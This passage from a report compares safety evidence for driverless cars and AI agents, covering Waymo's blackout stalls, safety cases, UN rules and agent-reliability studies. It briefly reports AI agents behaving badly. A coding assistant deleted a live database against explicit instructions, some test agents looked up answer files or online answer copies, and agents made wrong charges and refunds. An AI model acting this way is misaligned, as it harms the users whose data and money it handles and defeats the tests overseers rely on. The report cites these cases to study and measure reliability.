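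With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Suppose 30 assistants each need 20 seconds per request, so they can handle 90 a minute (the figures are invented). On an ordinary day, with ten requests a minute, no car waits. If a blackout brings 120 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After five minutes, 150 cars are stopped at junctions, and the next car to send a request will wait 100 seconds. The stopped cars block the streets even though each one is operating cautiously and as designed.

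Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. It added that some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The backlog became serious at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the effect on emergency services. The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

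The seven thousand crossings amount to a single trial of whether the fleet can cope with a large blackout. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent. The 3/n rule also treats the cars as independent. A stalled car doesn't count in the crash figures unless somebody hits it, so a fleet with an excellent crash record could still delay ambulances.

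Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the totals three weeks later. San Francisco wants the location and length of every stop, emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test those plans. The engineer Philip Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), saying regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

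California's new rules, adopted in April 2026, meet some of these demands. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report mileage and immobilised vehicles, which will make public part of the record that crash counts leave out.

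Waymo says it now raises an alert when requests about dead traffic signals surge, and can tell its cars that an area has lost power. Those changes address the failure that happened, but an earthquake that also cut the phone network would test the system in a different way.

### Whether a record survives an update

Under a strict reading of the 3/n rule, the mileage count restarts at zero with every software release. Waymo's fleet added about 170 million miles in the year to June 2026. At that pace, the fleet would have to run one unchanged version for about 19 months to reach 275 million miles, and no operator will leave known faults unrepaired for that long. No single version is therefore ever likely to have a sufficient record on deaths.

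After a release, the record of more common outcomes rebuilds quickly. In 3.4 million miles, human drivers would have about 13 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about two. If a release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice the increase in injury crashes within a week or two. Noticing the increase in serious injuries would take about a month. Tracking crashes this way helps catch a release that makes driving worse in general, but it would not have caught the school-bus fault, which caused no crashes.

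Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool data on different makers' braking systems. It relies on separate checks before each release to show that the new software is ready. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the company's effect on road safety so far. For predicting future safety, the pooled record is mainly evidence about how Waymo develops and checks its software, much as Google's trials with daily retraining were evidence for a procedure more than for any one policy.

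But a record of the process has to count releases. If 30 comparable releases in a row had introduced no new dangerous behaviour, the 3/n rule would still allow up to a 10% chance that the next one would. Waymo could not claim even that limit for a run of releases that included August 2025.

Old weaknesses can also persist after an update. In May 2026, Waymo recalled both its fifth- and sixth-generation software because, on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall that summer concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The crash comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have detected this fault. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. This removed the condition in which the cars had failed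 from their operating domain.

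## Safety cases and outside audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A firm can use one to explain why it believes its scenario tests and crash record together cover the car it is about to release. The explanation is needed because the tests show how a car fails but not how often, and the crash record comes from older software. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. In June 2026 the UN made them central to its rules for approving self-driving cars.

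### A safety case for one pedestrian crossing

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a driverless car approaches a marked crossing at 50 km/h (all figures are invented). The main claim is that the car will stop for a pedestrian who is already on the crossing, by day or night, on a dry or wet road. The engineers support this with two smaller claims, that the car detects the pedestrian from at least 30 metres away and that it needs less than 30 metres to stop.

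| Evidence | Claim it supports | Doubt it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated approaches, with the pedestrian always detected at 30 metres or more | The car detects the pedestrian in time | Real images may be harder to interpret than simulated ones |
| Track test on a wet road: after a 0.3-second delay, the car brakes at 5 m/s² | The car can stop in time | Worn tyres may grip less, and the test doesn't involve detection |
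| 600,000 real crossings with a pedestrian on them, and nobody hit | The main claim | The current software may behave differently from the versions that built up the record |

From the braking test, the stopping distance is

d = 13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9²/(2 × 5) = 4.2 + 19.3 = 23.5 m

which leaves a margin of 6.5 metres. The argument looks complete until an assessor asks about the weather in the simulated runs. If it was always dry, the case combines detection on a dry day with braking on a wet one. Suppose rain cuts the detection distance to 22 metres. The car would then reach the crossing at about 14 km/h, even though both test results are correct.

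The road record includes little rain. For 600,000 crossings without hitting anyone, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 200,000 on the collision rate. If only 1% of those crossings took place on rainy nights, the limit for rainy nights is one in 2,000. Writing a safety case requires someone to compare the weather in different tests, while a folder of test reports could contain the same facts without anyone having made that comparison.

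### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two share a technical basis but differ in legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they cover cars that can do all of the driving within a stated operating domain. The lowest level covered is Level 3, where the car drives itself in some situations but a person must take over when alerted. The regulations do not cover Level 2 systems, such as the one Mercedes now sells.

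First, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of responsibilities and procedures for managing risk from initial design to cars already on the road. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, independent auditors from inside and outside the company must review the system periodically. For example, an auditor might ask who can stop a software release and whether anyone has done so.

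Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible. For a simulator, this means knowing where its results are reliable. The authority judges whether the evidence is suitable and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

Drafts of the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs collects with the other working papers, let assessors run their own confirmatory tests, including at the edge of the operating domain or outside it. Assessors may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, which lets them test a weak point in the argument. If the car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that the final version deals with it. When tests involve people using the system, the participants can't all be engineers. The drafts also suggest judging test coverage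 by the driving environment, the skills required, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, though according to a footnote, none of these alone can robustly document coverage.

The safety case uses this material to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The car must also carry a data recorder, which officials can read to check the company's account. Cruise's first written report on its 2023 collision, for example, left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

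Monitoring will be more useful if it catches problems before a crash. The European Commission has tested two warning signs on American driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In pairs of one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Neither measure would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, because a car passing a stopped bus can have a clear road ahead.

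### The competent and careful driver

Under Regulation 185, an automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The regulation calls this a general concept and sets no numerical threshold. Under guidance discussed in July 2026, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records that no single approach is presumed better.

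A British proposal mentions two approaches, one that compares the car with a reference driver, such as a computer model that brakes after a human reaction time, and one that compares it with the behaviour expected of a good driver. The two can give different results, because a car with very fast reactions might avoid every collision that the reference driver avoids and still fail to slow down for a child standing near the kerb.

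Crash records don't settle whether a car meets the standard either. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the Department for Transport considers a careful and competent driver to be better than average, so a fleet could beat the benchmark and still fall short of the standard. When an earlier British government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher one. The department has kept it, partly because industry said that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it, although there is no agreed way to measure the careful and competent driver either.

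### Why the rules contain few pass marks

Regulators chose this approach deliberately. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

The older UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane, instead sets fixed limits that apply to every manufacturer. For example, the copy on the legal site Lexploria gives a minimum following distance of 26.7 metres at 60 km/h, which an inspector can measure. This method suits a car that follows traffic in one lane, but city driving involves far more situations than anyone can list. When the EU drafted its own rules for driverless vehicles, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the listed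 tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and too little with pedestrians and cyclists. A firm could also train a learned driver to pass a published list of tests without making it safer in other situations.

Flexible rules also made agreement easier. In the EU and Japan, an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both systems can accommodate a safety case. According to the Council of the European Union, a global technical regulation also needs a consensus vote, so the United States and China, as well as Europe, would have had to accept any hard limits.

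Safety cases make it harder for regulators to reject a car. A car that follows at 20 metres fails a rule that requires 26.7, but when a manufacturer argues that its car's risk is reasonable, the regulator needs people who can find the flaw in the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports safety cases but says the comparison with a human driver needs objective criteria. It also warns that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

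Countries that apply Regulation 185 will recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer has a reason to apply where it expects the fewest questions. This makes differences between assessors more serious. Guidance should reduce the differences, but the UN forum isn't due to adopt it until March 2027. In September 2026 Britain also pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa.

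*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The federation expects experience on the road to be the real test. It also wants liability to stay clear, so that users aren't held responsible while the system is driving.

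These rules are especially hard to apply to end-to-end driving networks. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns that such a network's decisions are opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. The testing guidance relies on the manufacturer finding that cause. With a single network, the manufacturer may be able to show only that the retrained version no longer fails in the same scene. A second drafting group has until January 2029 to propose amendments, and its list of topics includes end-to-end systems.

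### Where the rules apply

No country applies Regulation 185 yet, and it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported instead that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

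| Place | Main instrument | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 185 | Not yet in force; the EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 |
| Japan and South Korea | Regulation 185 | Not yet in force |
| United Kingdom | Regulation 185, alongside the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not yet in force; the government has consulted on its own safety principles |
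| United States | Global Technical Regulation 26 | No federal safety rule for automated driving; NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance |
| China | National standard GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
| Canada | Global Technical Regulation 26 | Must decide whether and how to adopt it |

The World Forum established the global technical regulation in June 2026, but it is only a template. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and to give notice if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into law, since American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the drafters that China had based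 its national standard on the draft but added more detailed provisions. China has evidently decided that a safety case alone leaves too much unspecified.

### What the voluntary standards ask of learned components

The UN rules let manufacturers decide how to build the safety argument, and several voluntary standards can help. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Waymo's school-bus problem falls under ISO 21448 because no component broke.

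Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to make the known hazardous ones safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, testing and driving, but the standard gives them no way to determine how many unknown hazards remain.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to AI components in road vehicles. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.) At the crossing, engineers would start from the claim that the car stops in time and derive a requirement for the pedestrian detector, perhaps the maximum share of pedestrians it may miss at 30 metres in rain. They would then specify how much rain and darkness the training and test data must contain, check the data against that specification, and argue that the remaining errors are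 acceptable. This process would give some structure to a decision that Heyn's interviewees had no way of making, though engineers would still have to choose the numbers.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for products that operate without human supervision. It lists many subjects that the case must address or justify leaving out, including the training data of learned components. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during use that would show when a claim is no longer true. In the example, a detection at 25 metres should count against the claim of 30 metres even if the car stops safely. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or a test that the car must pass, so a firm can follow it and still have a weak argument.

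### What a certificate covers

Outside inspectors often certify something much narrower than the safety of a car. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified NVIDIA's engineering processes under ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard. The certificate is evidence that NVIDIA has an orderly way of finding and handling security weaknesses, but not that its driving network reliably detects pedestrians.

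NVIDIA also states that its in-car operating system, DriveOS 6.0, meets the strictest level of ISO 26262. Meeting that level helps show that the operating system won't fail dangerously, for example by leaving the safety software without computing time, but not that the learned controller's commands are good.

In a third assessment, more directly concerned with driving, TÜV Rheinland examined DRIVE AV, the driving software in the Mercedes, against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA reports that the software passed but doesn't say which version the inspectors examined or what limits they found. Those details matter to a buyer as much as the pass, because the software in the car may have changed since then.

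Euro NCAP tests how a car behaves, including its automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The Mercedes CLA had the best overall result of the 49 models tested in 2025. But the rating also covers crash protection, and the assistance tests use selected situations, so a top rating isn't evidence that the car could drive itself.

When one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car, the two have to share the safety argument. Britain has considered letting authorities approve an automated driving system separately from the car, so that the supplier would go through one assessment instead of one for every car model. But its paper warns that the supplier might withhold information, as Heyn's interviewees had already found, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

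The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 to rely still more on processes. Under its plan, an audited management system for AI would cover data, training, testing and changes, and carmakers wouldn't need a new approval each time they updated a model. They could then repair faults faster. But Waymo's own checks before release did not prevent the school-bus fault. An approved process makes such faults less likely, but there seems to be little reason for an authority to give up the power to examine an updated model when the update changes how the car drives.

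### The case against safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to stop when they have enough. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. At the crossing, engineers doing this would simulate rain instead of running another 10,000 simulations in dry weather, as a team seeking approval might.

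The usual way to guard against flaws in a safety case is to make the search for them part of the case. Its writers record the doubts about each claim alongside the evidence, and a reviewer who gains nothing from approval looks for further doubts. This helps only if the reviewer has the time, the skill and access to the data.

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, weakened by a general belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had signed off the work without reading the contractor's reports.

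Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand, and written with more involvement from the people who operate the equipment. These changes reasonably address the complaint about paperwork, but they are difficult to make for a driverless car, whose safety case may have to cover thousands of scenarios and several suppliers. The UN rules partly address the related complaint that documents replace testing, because they require tests and let assessors run their own. The number of tests assessors run will depend on the authority.

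There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. William Greenwell and colleagues (2006) looked for fallacies in real safety arguments and found enough to classify them into types, so reviewers had evidently let faulty reasoning through. Accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases are hard to compare, because the change usually follows a disaster that also leads to new equipment, training and inspectors. An easier test would be to plant known faults in a safety case, such as simulations run only in dry weather, and count how many the assessors find.

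## How predictable general AI agents are in tests and in use

An assessor of a driverless car can measure how far ahead it detects a pedestrian and how far it travels before it stops. AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, have no such common measurements. The same agent may look up a population figure, change an airline booking and edit a program, so most tests report only its accuracy, meaning the share of tasks it completes correctly. A buyer can't tell from accuracy alone whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time, or whether it gives any warning of its failures.

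Rabanser and colleagues measured these other properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In one of the incidents that prompted their work, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and each has one checkable answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to simulated customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

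Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

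From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is how far repeated runs have the same outcome, the same actions and the same cost.
- Robustness is how much of the agent's accuracy survives rewording, faults and new formats.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success, so it covers only the early-warning sense of the word.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are.

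The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

The measure of consistent outcomes is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. Take two agents that are both 90% accurate. A steady agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the other one. Its p is 1 or 0 on every task, both of which give 1, so it scores 1. An erratic agent solves every task nine times in ten. Its p is always 0.9, and (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

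If an agent always fails the same task, its owner can find that task and give it to a person, but if it fails unpredictably one time in ten, the owner has to check every result or accept that a tenth of them will be wrong without knowing which.

Testing agents with only five runs per task makes them look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would pass all five runs on 59% of its tasks, so its performance on those tasks would look perfectly consistent. Its expected consistency score would be 0.71, although its true score is 0.64. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true score is zero.

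An early version of the study had a larger error in the opposite direction, because its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers noticed the error, and the researchers explain the correction on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they publish their scores. With the new formula, outcome consistency over the two sets of tasks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

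An agent can also score well on consistency by failing consistently. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model, one of the oldest tested, solved only 20.5% of tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency. A buyer therefore has to consider consistency together with accuracy.

### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

Calibration and discrimination are two predictability measures that are easy to confuse. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, and an agent that reports confidence at random would score 0.5.

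An agent that is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't discriminate between right and wrong results. Its owner knows what share of the results are wrong but not which ones to check.

The group's summary figure, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an accuracy of 79.5% and a Brier score of 0.844. An agent of equal accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence every time would score 0.837, only 0.007 lower. At 95% accuracy, an agent that always reported 95% confidence would score 0.95. The score can therefore rise with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at spotting its own mistakes, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of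 raw accuracy.

The researchers asked for confidence only after the agent had finished. That is early enough to stop a wrong answer from reaching a customer, but too late to stop an action the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

### What changed in two years

The table compares Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. All the scores come from Princeton University, and 1 is the best possible.

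| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration and rule-keeping have improved a great deal, but consistency has improved much less. Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks over 24 months of development, and hardly at all on GAIA. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The researchers suggest that an agent has fewer ways to go wrong on the airline tasks, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may follow an entirely different search.

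Most models handled broken tools well, but they varied widely in how well they handled reworded instructions. They also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do a task.

GPT-5.5 had a safety score of 0.96 but broke a rule in about 6% of airline tasks. If an airline's real requests resembled the test, that would be about 64 breaches in every 1,000 requests. The breaches in the test had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium breach counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind across all the models.

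### How small the gains are

Whether the differences in reliability look small depends partly on the scale. Over both sets of tasks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even a weak agent gets a high reliability score, because failing steadily counts as consistent and an agent that solves almost nothing has little accuracy to lose when a tool breaks. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 0.31 at the bottom of the range and 0.13 at the top, less than half as much.

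The six agents with accuracy above 65% also have the six highest reliability scores, but the link between accuracy and reliability is much weaker on GAIA alone. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* table for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy scores 0.82 for reliability and one with 79.2% accuracy scores 0.84.

The tests are also narrow. They include only 26 airline tasks, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points if each task always ends the same way. The increase in outcome consistency from 0.80 to 0.83 may therefore be chance. The researchers tried only one agent design for each set of tasks, and a different design around the same model could fail differently. Their safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which makes mistakes.

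Some agents tested on GAIA could open a file that contained the correct answer, and many went straight to copies of the answers online. The researchers blocked access to both before they published the final results.

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

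The data company Toloka tested a later model, GPT-5.6, on 711 office workflows, and counted a run as a success only if the final database was exactly right. The two versions it tested scored between 3.7 and 8.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5, even though both beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests. In the workflows that GPT-5.5 reliably completed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures were an unnecessary action or a wrong value written to the database. Toloka designed the test itself, and its strict marking may penalise some harmless extra actions. Still, a firm that had automated one of those workflows and switched to GPT-5.6 because of its better public scores would have found that the new agent consistently failed at a task the old one had reliably completed.

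### A time horizon is not a measure of dependability

The best-known chart of agents' progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

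*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for public models. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

Two models with the same horizon can differ completely in consistency. Suppose two models have a horizon of two hours, and one always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the rest. Its outcome consistency on those tasks is 1. If the other has an even chance of solving each task, its outcome consistency is 0. METR's results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the others.

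The horizon is also much shorter at higher rates of success. For GPT-5 it falls to 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough idea comes from extending a curve of the same kind through GPT-5's two known points:

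p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% horizon of 137 minutes. An 80% success rate at 25 minutes gives k ≈ 0.81. For p to reach 99%, t has to fall to about half a minute. This extrapolates far beyond the data, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. But it shows that a firm that needs 99 successes in 100 can rely on the agent only for tasks far shorter than its two-hour horizon.

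The horizon estimates for individual models are also uncertain, more so than the trend across models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR's tasks at the time included few long ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind the chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

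### Whether greater capability will settle the matter

If capability keeps growing this fast, separate work on reliability may prove unnecessary. An agent that never fails is consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher success rates.

Judging by the curve for GPT-5, the horizon must double about four times to cut failures tenfold on tasks of a fixed length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take roughly 15 months. The success rate on tasks that a model completes half the time would reach 99% after about two and a half years, and 99.9% after a little more than three and a half.

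Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan address this objection in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of their study. They accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they were rare enough. They say agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. The curve has nearly the same property, so the disagreement is less about the shape of progress than about its speed and whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

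The evidence on other kinds of work is mixed at best. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and an automatic check, though its November update added some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

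*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of agents. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index to make the comparison, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but only an enormous conversion error could explain the whole gap.

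Even if an agent reached 99.9%, current tests would be too small to show it. By the 3/n rule, an agent that solved all 165 GAIA tasks could still have a failure rate of up to 1.8% on similar tasks. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and repeating the same 165 doesn't count.

### What firms allowed agents to do in 2025

Firms that deployed agents in 2025 did not wait for them to reach 99.9%. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or a pilot phase. Respondents could skip questions, so the main figures are based on different numbers of responses.

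| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 systems |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 systems |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 systems |
| Another model checks the output | 52% | 31 systems |
| Team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Agent follows a workflow laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |

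Pan and colleagues conclude that firms deliberately trade capability for control. One interviewed team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works through each stage by itself but can't change the sequence. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without a fixed sequence, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

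Short runs make sense if errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37%. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, so the real decline is probably slower. The teams also gave reasons for the limits that are less related to predictability, such as the difficulty of the problem and the time each extra step takes.

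Some of the teams' other choices are more clearly connected to predictability. A new version of a supplier's model can break instructions and checks that a team has tuned to the old one, so some teams keep the old version running alongside the new one. Teams also preferred writing instructions for a ready-made model to training their own, partly because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade.

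Pan and colleagues describe the 74% figure as the share that relies mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so it shows only how many used human evaluation at all. Teams use people because some agents' work is hard to check automatically. A programmer can run a coding agent's work through automatic tests, while a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient has to wait. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results. Two of them sent low-confidence cases to experts and checked a random sample of the rest, which is sensible because some agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures.

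These findings don't measure how much capability the firms gave up, because nobody compared the same agent with and without the ten-step limit. The sample also favours firms that succeeded, since the 86 agents don't include abandoned ones, and many respondents came through events and networks connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Reliability was still a common worry. When respondents were asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more work.

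The limits may also have reflected what models could do at the time. When Pan and colleagues began, the time horizon on METR's chart was around an hour or two, and by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, so the ten-step figure could easily be out of date. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The human check may remain in use longer than the step limit. Cisco's survey respondents, for example, wanted approval gates even where they accepted high autonomy.

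Longer runs are also harder to check. A reviewer can read five steps of an insurance case in a few minutes, but an agent doing a task that would take a person 27 hours may take hundreds of actions and produce a result that needs most of a day to verify.

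## Which evidence carries over to general AI agents

The evidence firms accept for learned controllers depends on features of the machine or its surroundings. An AI agent's work may lack those features, especially if the agent can do many kinds of tasks.

| Evidence | Condition it rests on | Example from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario tests | The firm can describe the operating domain | A cut-in with four parameters |
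| Shields | The firm has a model of the surroundings and a fixed set of actions | An antenna that tilts up, holds or tilts down |
| Fallback controllers | There is a safe state within reach | A stopped robot arm |
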